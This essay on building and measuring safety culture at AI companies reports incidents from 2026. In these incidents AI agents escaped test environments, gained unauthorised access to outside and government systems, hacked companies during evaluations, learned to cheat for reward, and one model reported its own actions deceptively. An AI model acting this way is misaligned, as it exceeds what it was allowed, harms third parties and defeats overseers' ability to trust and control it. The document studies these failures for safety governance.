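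A new rule changes the default for the decision that on-call staff faced on 27 June. Previously, staff could let a test continue if they saw no need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and they don't have to persuade the people waiting for the results first.

The new safeguards soon failed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents escaped again in September, from a supposedly secure environment. A review then found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training for the second time on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was also reviewing its agents' behaviour on American government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US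 government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a company statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". But the company went from escape to pause in about a week this time, compared with about eight weeks from the first sightings in May to the discovery in July.

Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due out in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in evaluations of staying within what a user had authorised and of reporting its own actions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives her reasons. OpenAI had a finished product and a release date. Earlier in the year, executives in the same situation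 had reportedly put the schedule first.

The company gave something up with each of these decisions, but it also made them under heavy pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, senators were writing to Altman, and another attack would have been disastrous for a company preparing to sell shares. A firm with no safety culture might have stopped too. Helen Toner, the former director, called the August pause a positive sign because it gave the company time to meet a reasonable safety standard. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her view but cautioned that market pressure would help decide how long such efforts last. It also listed four people in senior safety or ethics roles who had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. New rules may depend less on such people than informal habits do, but someone still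 has to defend the rules when a launch is late.

### The same failure at other companies

OpenAI's rivals had similar incidents, which suggests that OpenAI's culture was not the main reason its agents escaped. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access while in use inside the company, which Anthropic discovered when the model emailed a researcher. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, both Anthropic and Meta said that their models had hacked real systems during tests. In September, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

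Suppose that each of the three rivals had a 30 per cent chance of such an incident if OpenAI's culture were the main cause, and an 80 per cent chance if the cause were common to the industry. The chance of all three having one would be 0.3³, or about 3 per cent, in the first case and 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, in the second. On these invented figures, the disclosures are about 19 times as likely if the cause is common to the industry. The real ratio is probably lower, because the companies copy one another's methods and their incidents are not independent.

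Direct evidence also points to a common cause. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to earn its reward by cheating. They then built similar monitoring tools. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reported that Google's case had a more ordinary cause, a mistake its testing partner made in setting up the environment. Companies that train models the same way and test them in a hurry will have escapes, whatever their founders believed.

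Culture is more likely to affect how quickly people notice an escape, whom they tell and whether they stop. OpenAI's record on these points is poor, but Google's is not clearly better. Gemini's break-ins happened in May, during an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, and the public did not learn of them for about four months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). Staff at both companies knew about a serious near miss long before outsiders did.

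OpenAI has the most known cases. By late September, its systems had broken into organisations, or tried to, in about a dozen incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that the problem was in a sense specific to OpenAI because its security seemed very bad and its training careless, though he thought the other companies were not much better. The count may exaggerate the difference. Recorded errors can be a misleading measure of safety, as in Edmondson's study, where the better hospital units had more of them. After July, OpenAI searched its own records, and journalists and outside researchers looked for traces of its agents. No one is known to have searched as thoroughly for traces of its rivals' agents.

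The companies also responded differently from what their histories would suggest. OpenAI, whose employees had accused it of rushing, paused training that summer. Jackson and Ford criticised Anthropic, supposedly the more cautious company, for not responding to the pause even though it had security incidents of its own. Anthropic announced a comparable delay only at the end of November. Its incidents were less serious than the Hugging Face attack, so it had less reason to stop. The size of each company's scandal predicts the order of the pauses better than its founders' values do.

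## How is a safety culture built, and does it prevent accidents?

OpenAI responded to the escapes of 2026 with stricter rules on monitoring and on when staff must stop a test. Airlines, navies and factories have used similar rules for decades, and some have kept records long enough to show whether accidents became rarer. Psychologists have compared thousands of ordinary workplaces to see whether a better safety climate goes with fewer injuries.

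### Climate and injuries

A safety culture does help prevent accidents, though the link is modest. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 earlier studies in industries from mining to health care. Across 13 samples covering 421 work groups and organisations, shared safety climate had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents or injuries, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. The correlation was weaker for each worker's own view of the climate, at −0.14 across 27 samples with 27,639 people. *Safety climate and safety outcomes* (Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst, 2018) also found −0.14 for individuals, across 47 samples with 29,003 people.

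In both analyses, individuals' views of the safety climate correlated much more strongly with how safely people behaved, at 0.49. But the same workers often rated both the climate and the behavior, so some of the correlation may come from people who like their employer giving high marks to everything.

Injuries may also affect safety climate. A worker who sees a colleague fall from a broken ladder will probably conclude that managers care little about safety and say so in the next survey. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterward. Climate predicted a group's later injuries with a correlation of −0.24 (11 samples, 448 groups), while injuries predicted its later climate slightly better, at −0.29 (10 samples, 251 groups). With so few groups, the difference could easily be chance.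 Jiang and colleagues found a weaker link when researchers measured climate first, but an earlier analysis by Sharon Clarke had found a stronger one.

If half of 200 work groups had a better safety climate and half of the 200 later had many injuries, a correlation of −0.24 would put 38 of the 100 better-climate groups in the high-injury half, compared with 62 of the other 100. Some of that gap may come from a third factor, such as money, since a profitable firm can afford both newer machines and more attentive supervisors. Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues combined followed workplaces over time, and *Enhancing hospital safety*, a 2025 study, still called for research to establish causality.

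*The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* combined 100 samples from studies of safety training. Training improved workers' knowledge by 0.87 standard deviations but their voluntary participation in safety work by only 0.25. It appears to be better at teaching people what to do than at getting them to go beyond what the rules require. The analysis did not cover accidents.

All this evidence concerns injuries to workers, and a company can prevent falls and burns but still fail to prevent a catastrophe. On 20 April 2010, managers were visiting the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig to mark seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss work. The well blew out that night and killed 11 people. The correlations therefore make it plausible that culture affects safety at an AI company, but they are weak evidence of how much it would reduce the risk of a disaster.

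### Can culture protect a complex system?

In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called them high-reliability organisations. The psychologist Karl Weick and two colleagues argued in 1999 that people in such organisations habitually look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, and in a crisis let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

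In one story from the carrier *Carl Vinson*, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony. Everyone on board learned that admitting a mistake would bring praise, even if it disrupted flight operations.

After studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems with two properties. The first is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that operators can't predict or observe. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but not that it had stuck open. The second is tight coupling, in which one step follows another so quickly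 that nobody has time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact. In 1966, part of the fuel melted at the Fermi reactor near Detroit after a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

Perrow also thought that such systems make contradictory demands on their staff. Complex interactions require staff on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly. The Berkeley researchers replied that carrier crews do both, obeying a strict hierarchy in routine work and deferring to expertise when something goes wrong. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a second space shuttle, described this ability to switch as the hallmark of a high-reliability organisation. It found that neither Perrow's theory nor the Berkeley researchers' theory fully explained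 the accident.

Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, mistaking it for an intruder. His alarm set off the wrong signal at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there ran to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them before take-off. Defenders of high-reliability theory can point out that the arsenal has never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but Sagan's cases suggest that luck contributed.

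The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a good culture cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 26 per cent to 3 per cent. This would fit both Perrow's view that the danger never disappears and the Berkeley group's view that culture matters a great deal. The right policy then depends on how bad one disaster would be. Perrow favoured abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons because he thought even a small chance of disaster was too high.

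AI development has many complex interactions, as the agents that built their own message board showed, but how tightly coupled it is varies. Engineers can halt a training run without the overheating risk of shutting down a reactor, so they often have time to think. They have much less time once agents are acting on outside computers, and they can't recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

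### Learning from near misses

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misread an ambiguous chart and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting errors, but pilots were reluctant to confess them to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the scheme since 1976. A pilot or controller describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove the name, return the part of the form that identifies the sender, and put the account in a public database. If the pilot reports within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty for an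 unintentional violation, though this policy does not cover crimes or accidents.

Pilots and others have sent well over a million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports prevented, partly because after the TWA crash the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are getting too close to the ground. The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger, as it was in Edmondson's hospital units.

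### Error, recklessness and the right to stop

People will also report more within their own company if they know what conduct the company punishes. The version of "just culture" that the engineer and lawyer David Marx popularised separates three kinds of conduct. For example, a tester at an AI company might run a model without the required monitor. If she pressed the wrong one of two similar buttons, the company should console her and redesign the buttons. If she skipped the monitor because her whole team does so to save time, managers should coach the team and remove the reason for hurrying. If she knew the model was dangerous and turned the monitor off anyway, they should discipline her.

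The psychologist James Reason proposed checking such judgements by asking whether colleagues with the same training would have done the same thing in her place. If they would have, punishing her will teach the others to keep quiet and leave the cause unfixed. But the check can also excuse a bad habit that everyone shares. Kroll and colleagues describe a "no blame" approach as common in high-reliability organisations. They cite Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost for this, but Wachter and Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had taken the approach too far, and that doctors who persistently failed to wash their hands should face penalties.

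Stop-work authority goes further than reporting, because it lets someone interrupt a job without first convincing a manager. Workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. This authority helps little if people fear the consequences of using it. NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this "did not reflect reality".

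### Independent experts and safety pay

An independent technical authority is a group of engineers whose approval a project needs but whose budget and careers the project's managers do not control. These engineers can refuse approval without harming their own prospects, but they can also lose touch with the work. At a 2003 congressional hearing, Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation, which checks space launches for the US Air Force, described how it balances independence with knowledge of the work. His organisation is completely separate from the programmes it oversees but works closely with them (SpaceRef, *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*).

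Staff judge what a company values by what it pays and promotes people for. According to testimony at the same hearing, the chemical company DuPont rewards people who bring safety problems to light. Many firms instead reward low injury counts, which gives workers a reason to hide injuries. Beus and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing such rewards. Counting minor injuries can also lead firms to reward the wrong thing. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 because, by its own measures, that was its best year for safety, despite the 11 deaths. The executives later donated the money.

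An AI company would repeat this error if it paid staff a bonus for having no escaped agents, because they would have less reason to search the logs. Rewarding the engineer who finds an escape would work better, at least until people began to report trivial ones for the reward.

### SUBSAFE after the Thresher

The US Navy's submarine force is the best-known example of an organisation that changed its safety habits long after its founding. On 10 April 1963 the submarine *USS Thresher* sank during deep-diving tests off Massachusetts with 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that flooding had carried the submarine below the depth its hull could withstand. Within the year the Navy had created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, describes it in *USS Thresher* (2023).

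SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of the hull and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. It covers only the systems that touch seawater or that the crew would need to recover from flooding. Inspectors certify the design, materials, manufacture and testing of those systems. The Navy keeps the records for the submarine's whole life and can use them to trace a piece of metal back to the mine. If the evidence for a part is missing, the Navy will not certify it, even if the part is probably sound. Managers who want to put to sea must show that the submarine is safe, so an engineer with doubts does not have to prove it dangerous. Managers can choose among solutions that the technical authority has approved, but they can't overrule it to save time.

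From the start of the First World War to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. From then until April 2023, it lost only one more, the *USS Scorpion* in 1968. Kroll and colleagues count the *Scorpion* as a SUBSAFE ship and blame its loss on a hurried overhaul in which the Navy had cut safety work. NAVSEA says that the submarine was not certified and that the cause of its loss is unknown. If NAVSEA is right, the Navy has never lost a certified submarine, but it was still sending an uncertified one to sea five years after the *Thresher* sank.

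These figures are weaker evidence for SUBSAFE than they appear, because most of the 16 losses involved the primitive submarines of earlier decades. Between the end of the Second World War and the start of SUBSAFE, a period of just under 18 years, the Navy lost three submarines: the *Cochino*, the *Stickleback* and the *Thresher*. It lost one in the next 60 years. If the risk had never changed, the chance of at least three of those four losses falling in the earlier period would be about 4 per cent. But the Navy began SUBSAFE because of the *Thresher*, so the earlier period was bound to end with a loss. If we exclude the *Thresher*, the chance of at least two of the other three losses falling in that period is 13 per cent. The comparison also counts the *Stickleback*, which sank after a collision, a type of accident SUBSAFE does not aim to prevent.

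Over the same 60 years, the Soviet and Russian navies lost at least four nuclear submarines at sea, so nuclear submarines had not become safe for every navy, though those navies also had different designs and less money. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues that SUBSAFE could have prevented the sinking of the *Thresher*. It is based on a volunteer research team's study of thousands of pages that a lawsuit forced the Navy to release. The programme probably saved at least one crew, but it is not possible to identify which.

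Success then created a new difficulty, because a sailor may never see an accident in a whole career. "How do you keep people believing that you still can have one?" asked Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT (reported in WHRO, 2023). The Navy responds with an annual training session at which every employee in the programme hears about the *Thresher*.

The Navy had several advantages over a company. It had operated submarines since 1900 and had no rival to lose customers to if it delayed a voyage. It could give orders to its crews and set conditions for its shipyards. The disaster had also killed colleagues of the people who had to change. Researchers on path dependence think an organisation needs this kind of outside shock to leave an old pattern.

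### Why NASA's reforms did not hold

NASA had a similar shock in 1986, when Challenger broke apart. On 1 February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had knocked a hole in the wing at launch, and hot gas entered through it during re-entry. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and managers had come to treat it as a repair problem.

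The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had only partly carried out the safety reforms recommended after Challenger. The commission that investigated Challenger had asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the projects it checked. NASA created a headquarters safety office within months, but its head lacked that authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the projects they inspected. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990, but NASA did not change the funding. In 1996 it began handing much of the shuttle's operation, including safety work, to a single contractor, and cut tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections.

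Another warning came in 1999, when a review team reported that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk. Three years later a task force found that NASA still had no independent safety group with the power to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force suggested giving such a group one of three "keys", so that no shuttle could launch without its consent.

NASA had also replaced senior managers after Challenger, yet its "human space flight culture remained intact", according to the *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* published by Space.com. By 2003, old habits such as giving in to schedule pressure "had returned", according to a passage of the report quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *NASA's failure to ensure safety in human space flight*. The first phrase implies that the reforms never took hold, while the second implies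 that the old habits had gone away for a time. The historian Alex Roland preferred the second account, telling the Los Angeles Times (2003) that NASA had at first responded "in just the right way" and that its resolve had then eroded.

Both accounts have some support. The auditors' 1990 findings show that from the start the safety staff were not independent enough, while the cuts of the 1990s removed existing checks. NASA could not have told from its flights that anything was wrong. It flew 87 missions between the two accidents, and if each had carried a 1 per cent risk of losing the shuttle, the chance of losing none would have been 42 per cent.

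The board's account is less independent of earlier research than it appears. Diane Vaughan, who had developed the idea of normalised deviance from the Challenger case, largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Her agreement with her own theory adds little evidence for it. The facts about money and authority are stronger evidence, because the auditors and the review teams had recorded them before Columbia's final flight.

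The contrast with SUBSAFE suggests that a reform lasts longer when it gives somebody power independent of the project's managers. But this compares only two organisations, and the shuttle was probably more dangerous than a submarine. NASA was also under pressure to fly shuttles to build a space station, whereas a navy can keep an uncertified submarine in port.

### What AI companies have adopted

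| Method | Nearest equivalent at an AI company | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential near-miss reporting | Internal hotlines; reports of serious incidents to state officials | A neutral body that collects near misses from every company and protects those who report them |
| Just culture | Policies against retaliation | A published rule for telling honest error from recklessness |
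| Authority to stop work | OpenAI's on-call responders, who must pause after the most severe alerts | The same right for any employee who sees a danger |
| Independent technical authority | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee; outside evaluators | A permanent staff of engineers whose signature a launch requires |
| Safety in pay and promotion | Little public evidence of any | Rewards for finding problems, even when they delay a release |

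The companies have mostly adopted the parts of a safety culture that managers can create by writing a policy. The missing parts would require them to trust an outsider or give up some control, which NASA's headquarters never fully did.

The most striking gap is in near-miss reporting. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but the public did not hear about it until four months later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This resembles the two flights near Dulles. However, Anthropic had published a related incident of its own before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI still did not prevent it, so reporting helps only if other developers act on it.

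AI companies may keep near-miss reports private because rivals could learn from them how the companies train their models, and prosecutors could use them as admissions. Airlines compete too, but they share an interest in preventing crashes because a crash at one airline frightens passengers of them all. An AI disaster might similarly frighten the whole industry's customers. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could collect reports, though staff may trust it no more than pilots trusted the FAA. AI companies do have an advantage over airlines in the 1970s, because their agents' actions usually leave electronic records that the companies can search for near misses without waiting for someone to report them.

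### Why AI is a hard case

In 2023 David Manheim, who studies large-scale risks, argued that AI companies would struggle to copy the safety cultures of older industries. People in a safety culture usually agree about what they are trying to prevent, as a submarine crew does about flooding. AI researchers disagree about whether the main danger is biased decisions, criminal misuse or human extinction. A submarine crew also stays alert to the danger because its members share it, while the worst harms from AI would be rare, in the future, and mostly suffered by people outside the company.

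Manheim also argued that running through a checklist before every flight reminds pilots of the hazards, but nobody can write a complete checklist for a danger that has never occurred. The AI field also took its habits from universities, which value openness, and from start-ups, which value speed. He thought companies were not hiring people who cared about safety culture, and warned that habits become hard to change once they form. He suggested substitutes for routine, including teams that try to make a model misbehave, systematic attempts to imagine future failures, and audits. He expected audits to work best at companies that already cared about safety, though they could at least publicly expose those that did not.

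Events have weakened parts of this argument. Anthropic screened its early recruits for concern about AI risk, so the complaint about hiring does not fit every company. Near misses are also no longer scarce. OpenAI could use the Hugging Face attack as the Navy uses the loss of the *Thresher*, if it tells new employees about the attack every year. But the attack killed nobody, and it hit another firm's computers, so it may not make engineers feel personally at risk.

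There is still no agreement about the hazards. In "Unsafe at any AUC", published in July 2026, Kroll and colleagues draw on the same disasters as Manheim and share his view that organisations matter more than technical fixes. But they reject talk of existential risk from AI as a distraction from the harms that existing systems cause, while many of Anthropic's staff joined because of that risk. A company that tested a model for discrimination in hiring could satisfy the first group, while the second still believed it had ignored the main danger.

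Kroll and colleagues also explain how a method can fail after a company adopts it. Some firms appoint an official critic to look for flaws in a plan, but experiments on group decisions have found that such critics have little effect when colleagues know the critic is playing a part. A critic needs independence, access to the facts, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. The paper uses Silicon Valley Bank as an example of a company that rejected bad news. When the bank's own risk staff found that rising interest rates would endanger it, the bank changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, depositors fled and the bank collapsed.

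For these reasons the paper warns that the elements of a safety culture do not reduce risk by predictable amounts in the way a better lock might. The Navy created SUBSAFE by order within a year, but the order could only establish records, inspections and powers. The Navy still has to remind its employees every year why these matter, as it has for decades.

### Is "culture" too vague to explain anything?

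Some critics would stop using the word "culture". After an accident, investigators find that people tolerated a danger, conclude that the culture was poor, and then cite the poor culture as a cause. That reasoning is circular, and it would fit almost any accident. The sociologist Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that managers and engineers like the word because it draws attention away from who has power over whom. Perrow had made the same complaint about Vaughan's account of Challenger. Researchers who measure safety climate also disagree about what it includes. Beus and colleagues found questionnaires that divided it into anywhere from one to twelve parts. Some included questions about how dangerous the job was, which alone would link "climate" scores to injuries.

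One reply is to make narrower claims before accidents happen. Beus and colleagues found that workers' belief in management's commitment to safety predicted later injuries somewhat better than overall safety climate did, with a correlation of −0.30 in 10 samples of 431 groups. An investigator who had measured this belief before an accident would avoid circular reasoning. This approach works for common injuries, but such predictions are much harder to check for disasters that may happen once or never.

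Another reply is that rules and incentives do not explain everything. NASA's employees had permission to stop an operation, but hardly anyone seems to have used it when foam struck Columbia. A critic could answer that engineers feared for their careers, and that this incentive explains their inaction without any appeal to culture. Changing the incentive would test the two explanations. Suppose a company guarantees that nobody will suffer for stopping a test. If staff begin to stop doubtful tests within weeks, fear was the obstacle. If they believe the guarantee but still let the tests run because they no longer see a strange result as a reason to stop, the problem is cultural.

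## How can a company's safety culture be measured?

Staff may let a doubtful test go ahead because they are afraid or because it no longer seems odd to them, and the only way to find out which is to ask them or watch them work. Psychologists and nuclear inspectors have done both for decades. Outsiders judging AI companies have mostly had to grade the companies' published documents instead, although a few evaluators began working inside the companies in 2026.

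### Questionnaires

The psychologist Dov Zohar published the first widely used safety-climate questionnaire in 1980. He gave workers in 20 Israeli factories 40 statements about topics such as managers' attitudes to safety, the standing of the safety officer, and whether working safely helped their chances of promotion. Workers in the same factory tended to agree. Experienced safety inspectors, who had not relied on the workers' answers, ranked the factories in broadly the same order as the questionnaire scores.

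A team of Nordic researchers published a newer questionnaire, NOSACQ-50, in 2011. Employees rate their agreement with 50 statements from 1 to 4. One statement is "Management looks the other way when someone is careless with safety". Others cover whether staff accept risks when the schedule is tight, and whether fear of punishment discourages them from reporting near misses. The researchers reverse the scale for negative statements, so a high score is always good. They treat an average above 3.3 as good and one below 2.7 as low.

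A company-wide average on a safety culture survey can hide a low score in the group that matters most. Suppose 300 researchers at an AI company average 3.4, while the 100 people who prepare launches, and are closest to release decisions, average 2.6. The company's average is 3.2, which looks fairly good. Publishing results by team would reveal the difference, but in a team of six it might also reveal who gave which answers.

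The questionnaires also cover the wrong danger, since both teams wrote them for workers who might get hurt on the job. An AI company would need new statements, such as "My manager would support me if I delayed a launch to repeat a safety test". Researchers would then have to check again whether the answers match independent evidence, as Zohar did with the inspectors' rankings.

### Interviews, observation and ladders

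People may not say what they think on a questionnaire, and they can't report assumptions they no longer notice. So when a country asks the IAEA to assess the safety culture of a nuclear plant, the agency's assessors read documents, survey and interview staff, hold group discussions and sit in on meetings. The agency's 2016 guide to self-assessment advises describing the culture before comparing it with the agency's standards, so that assessors don't look only for what the standards mention.

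Suppose every engineer says in an interview that anyone may question a decision, but nobody does so in the five meetings an observer attends. The mismatch may reveal an assumption that no engineer would have stated. People behave better when someone is watching, but most find it hard to keep that up for long.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed nine traits of a healthy safety culture in 2011, including a questioning attitude and an environment where people feel free to raise concerns. The list is a policy statement, so a plant doesn't break the law by lacking a trait. But when inspectors find a fault at a plant, they also record whether a weakness in its culture contributed. Tying a judgement about culture to a particular event makes it harder to dispute than a general impression.

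The commission had strengthened its oversight of culture after workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. Until then, the commission had considered the plant a good performer.

Other researchers sort organisations into types. The sociologist Ron Westrum distinguished three by how they treat bad news. Managers in a pathological organisation punish people who report it, those in a bureaucratic one tolerate them but may do nothing, and those in a generative one encourage reports and act on them. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with the oil company Shell, expanded this into five ascending levels: pathological, reactive, calculative, proactive and generative. A reactive company works hard on safety after each accident, a calculative one has a system for every known hazard, and a proactive one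 looks for problems before they do harm.

OpenAI would be hard to place on this ladder because it rewrote its monitoring rules after the Hugging Face breach, as a reactive company would, but already had the thresholds and reports typical of a calculative one. A company may well be on different rungs for different hazards, and managers who place their own company have a reason to rate it too highly. The ladder is probably more useful for starting a discussion among staff than for ranking companies.

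Software companies already use a questionnaire based on Westrum's types. DORA, a research group that Google bought in 2018, has asked software developers whether their teams punish people who report failures. Google could ask the people who test Gemini the same question.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of AI companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies until 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to seven outside experts. It also sent each company 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai replied.

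Experts gave grades from A+ to F in the domains they knew about, using absolute standards, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The table compares the results with those in the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Overall score, December 2025 | Overall score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Governance and accountability, July 2026 |
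|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C− |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, to just below the boundary at 2.3. The institute also added two indicators and a new expert between the two editions, and either change could have moved the score that far. xAI's fall is much larger, but xAI had stopped answering the institute's questions, so the experts had less information.

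The indicator closest to culture is whether employees feel they can safely report concerns, judged by leaders' behaviour, past incidents and other outside evidence. The experts found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had treated people who raised concerns worse than their policies implied. They were harshest about Meta, which had enforced an agreement barring a former employee from criticising it. The Future of Life Institute concedes that by concentrating on practices it can document, it may undervalue things that are hard to measure, "such as safety culture".

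The public record turned out to omit important information. An index published in July 2026, the same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, gave the company its highest score for risk assessment. The institute had noticed from OpenAI's disclosures that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and it recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. But OpenAI had not disclosed that some of its staff had already seen agents reaching the internet without permission, so the experts couldn't have known about it.

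### What does 75 per cent for risk culture measure?

The December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 items, including risk culture. A framework could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each item, depending on how fully it covered the subject. It scored well on risk culture if it committed the company to a strong risk culture or to things that help build one, such as training and safety drills.

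NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, received the highest score for risk culture, 75 per cent. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of engineers, researchers and product managers. It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers can point out early signs of risk.

The researchers scored only the framework and did not check whether NVIDIA followed it, for example by interviewing engineers or asking when drills took place. The 75 per cent therefore measures how specifically NVIDIA wrote about risk culture in one public document. The same framework received 10 per cent for encouraging staff to speak up and zero for internal audit, external audit and board oversight, so it is unclear who would notice if the drills stopped.

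Risk culture hardly affects a company's total score. It is one of three equal parts of the culture score, which makes up a tenth of the governance score. Governance makes up a quarter of the total score, so risk culture counts for 1/120 of the total. NVIDIA's 75 per cent for risk culture contributes about 0.6 of a percentage point to its total of 16 per cent.

xAI's result is stranger. It received 50 per cent for risk culture, five times OpenAI's score, partly because its framework says that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Across all three culture items, xAI averaged 58 per cent, second only to Anthropic's 63. Yet the experts who graded the AI Safety Index, with more evidence in front of them, gave xAI an F for governance and found no sign of a meaningful safety team. The two results are compatible, because a company can write well about a culture it doesn't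 have.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents don't necessarily show how it behaves. They point out that xAI's draft framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on hacking tests. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained the thresholds.

But the example also shows why documents are worth scoring. If xAI had not published its thresholds, outsiders could not have seen that it dropped them. NVIDIA's statement about drills could also become measurable if the company published when each drill took place, who took part and what changed afterwards.

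### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to a company's staff and records could check whether such drills happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught a problem like the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. One example it gives is how a company responds to worrying behaviour, which is very close to what safety researchers mean by culture.

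METR tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before the breach. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that the four companies were using internally. The companies could ask METR to withhold information, but METR stated that, except where noted, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions. This kind of statement helps readers who can't see the withheld material, though they still have to trust METR.

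METR wrote in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its deep access had let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. It considered periodic reviews of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Periodic reviews still leave gaps. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face 117 days after the period METR had assessed.

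In September 2026 the heads of several companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as an employee. Anthropic and OpenAI then made formal arrangements:

- **Anthropic.** According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, with desks and equipment at Anthropic's offices, and that the company can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.
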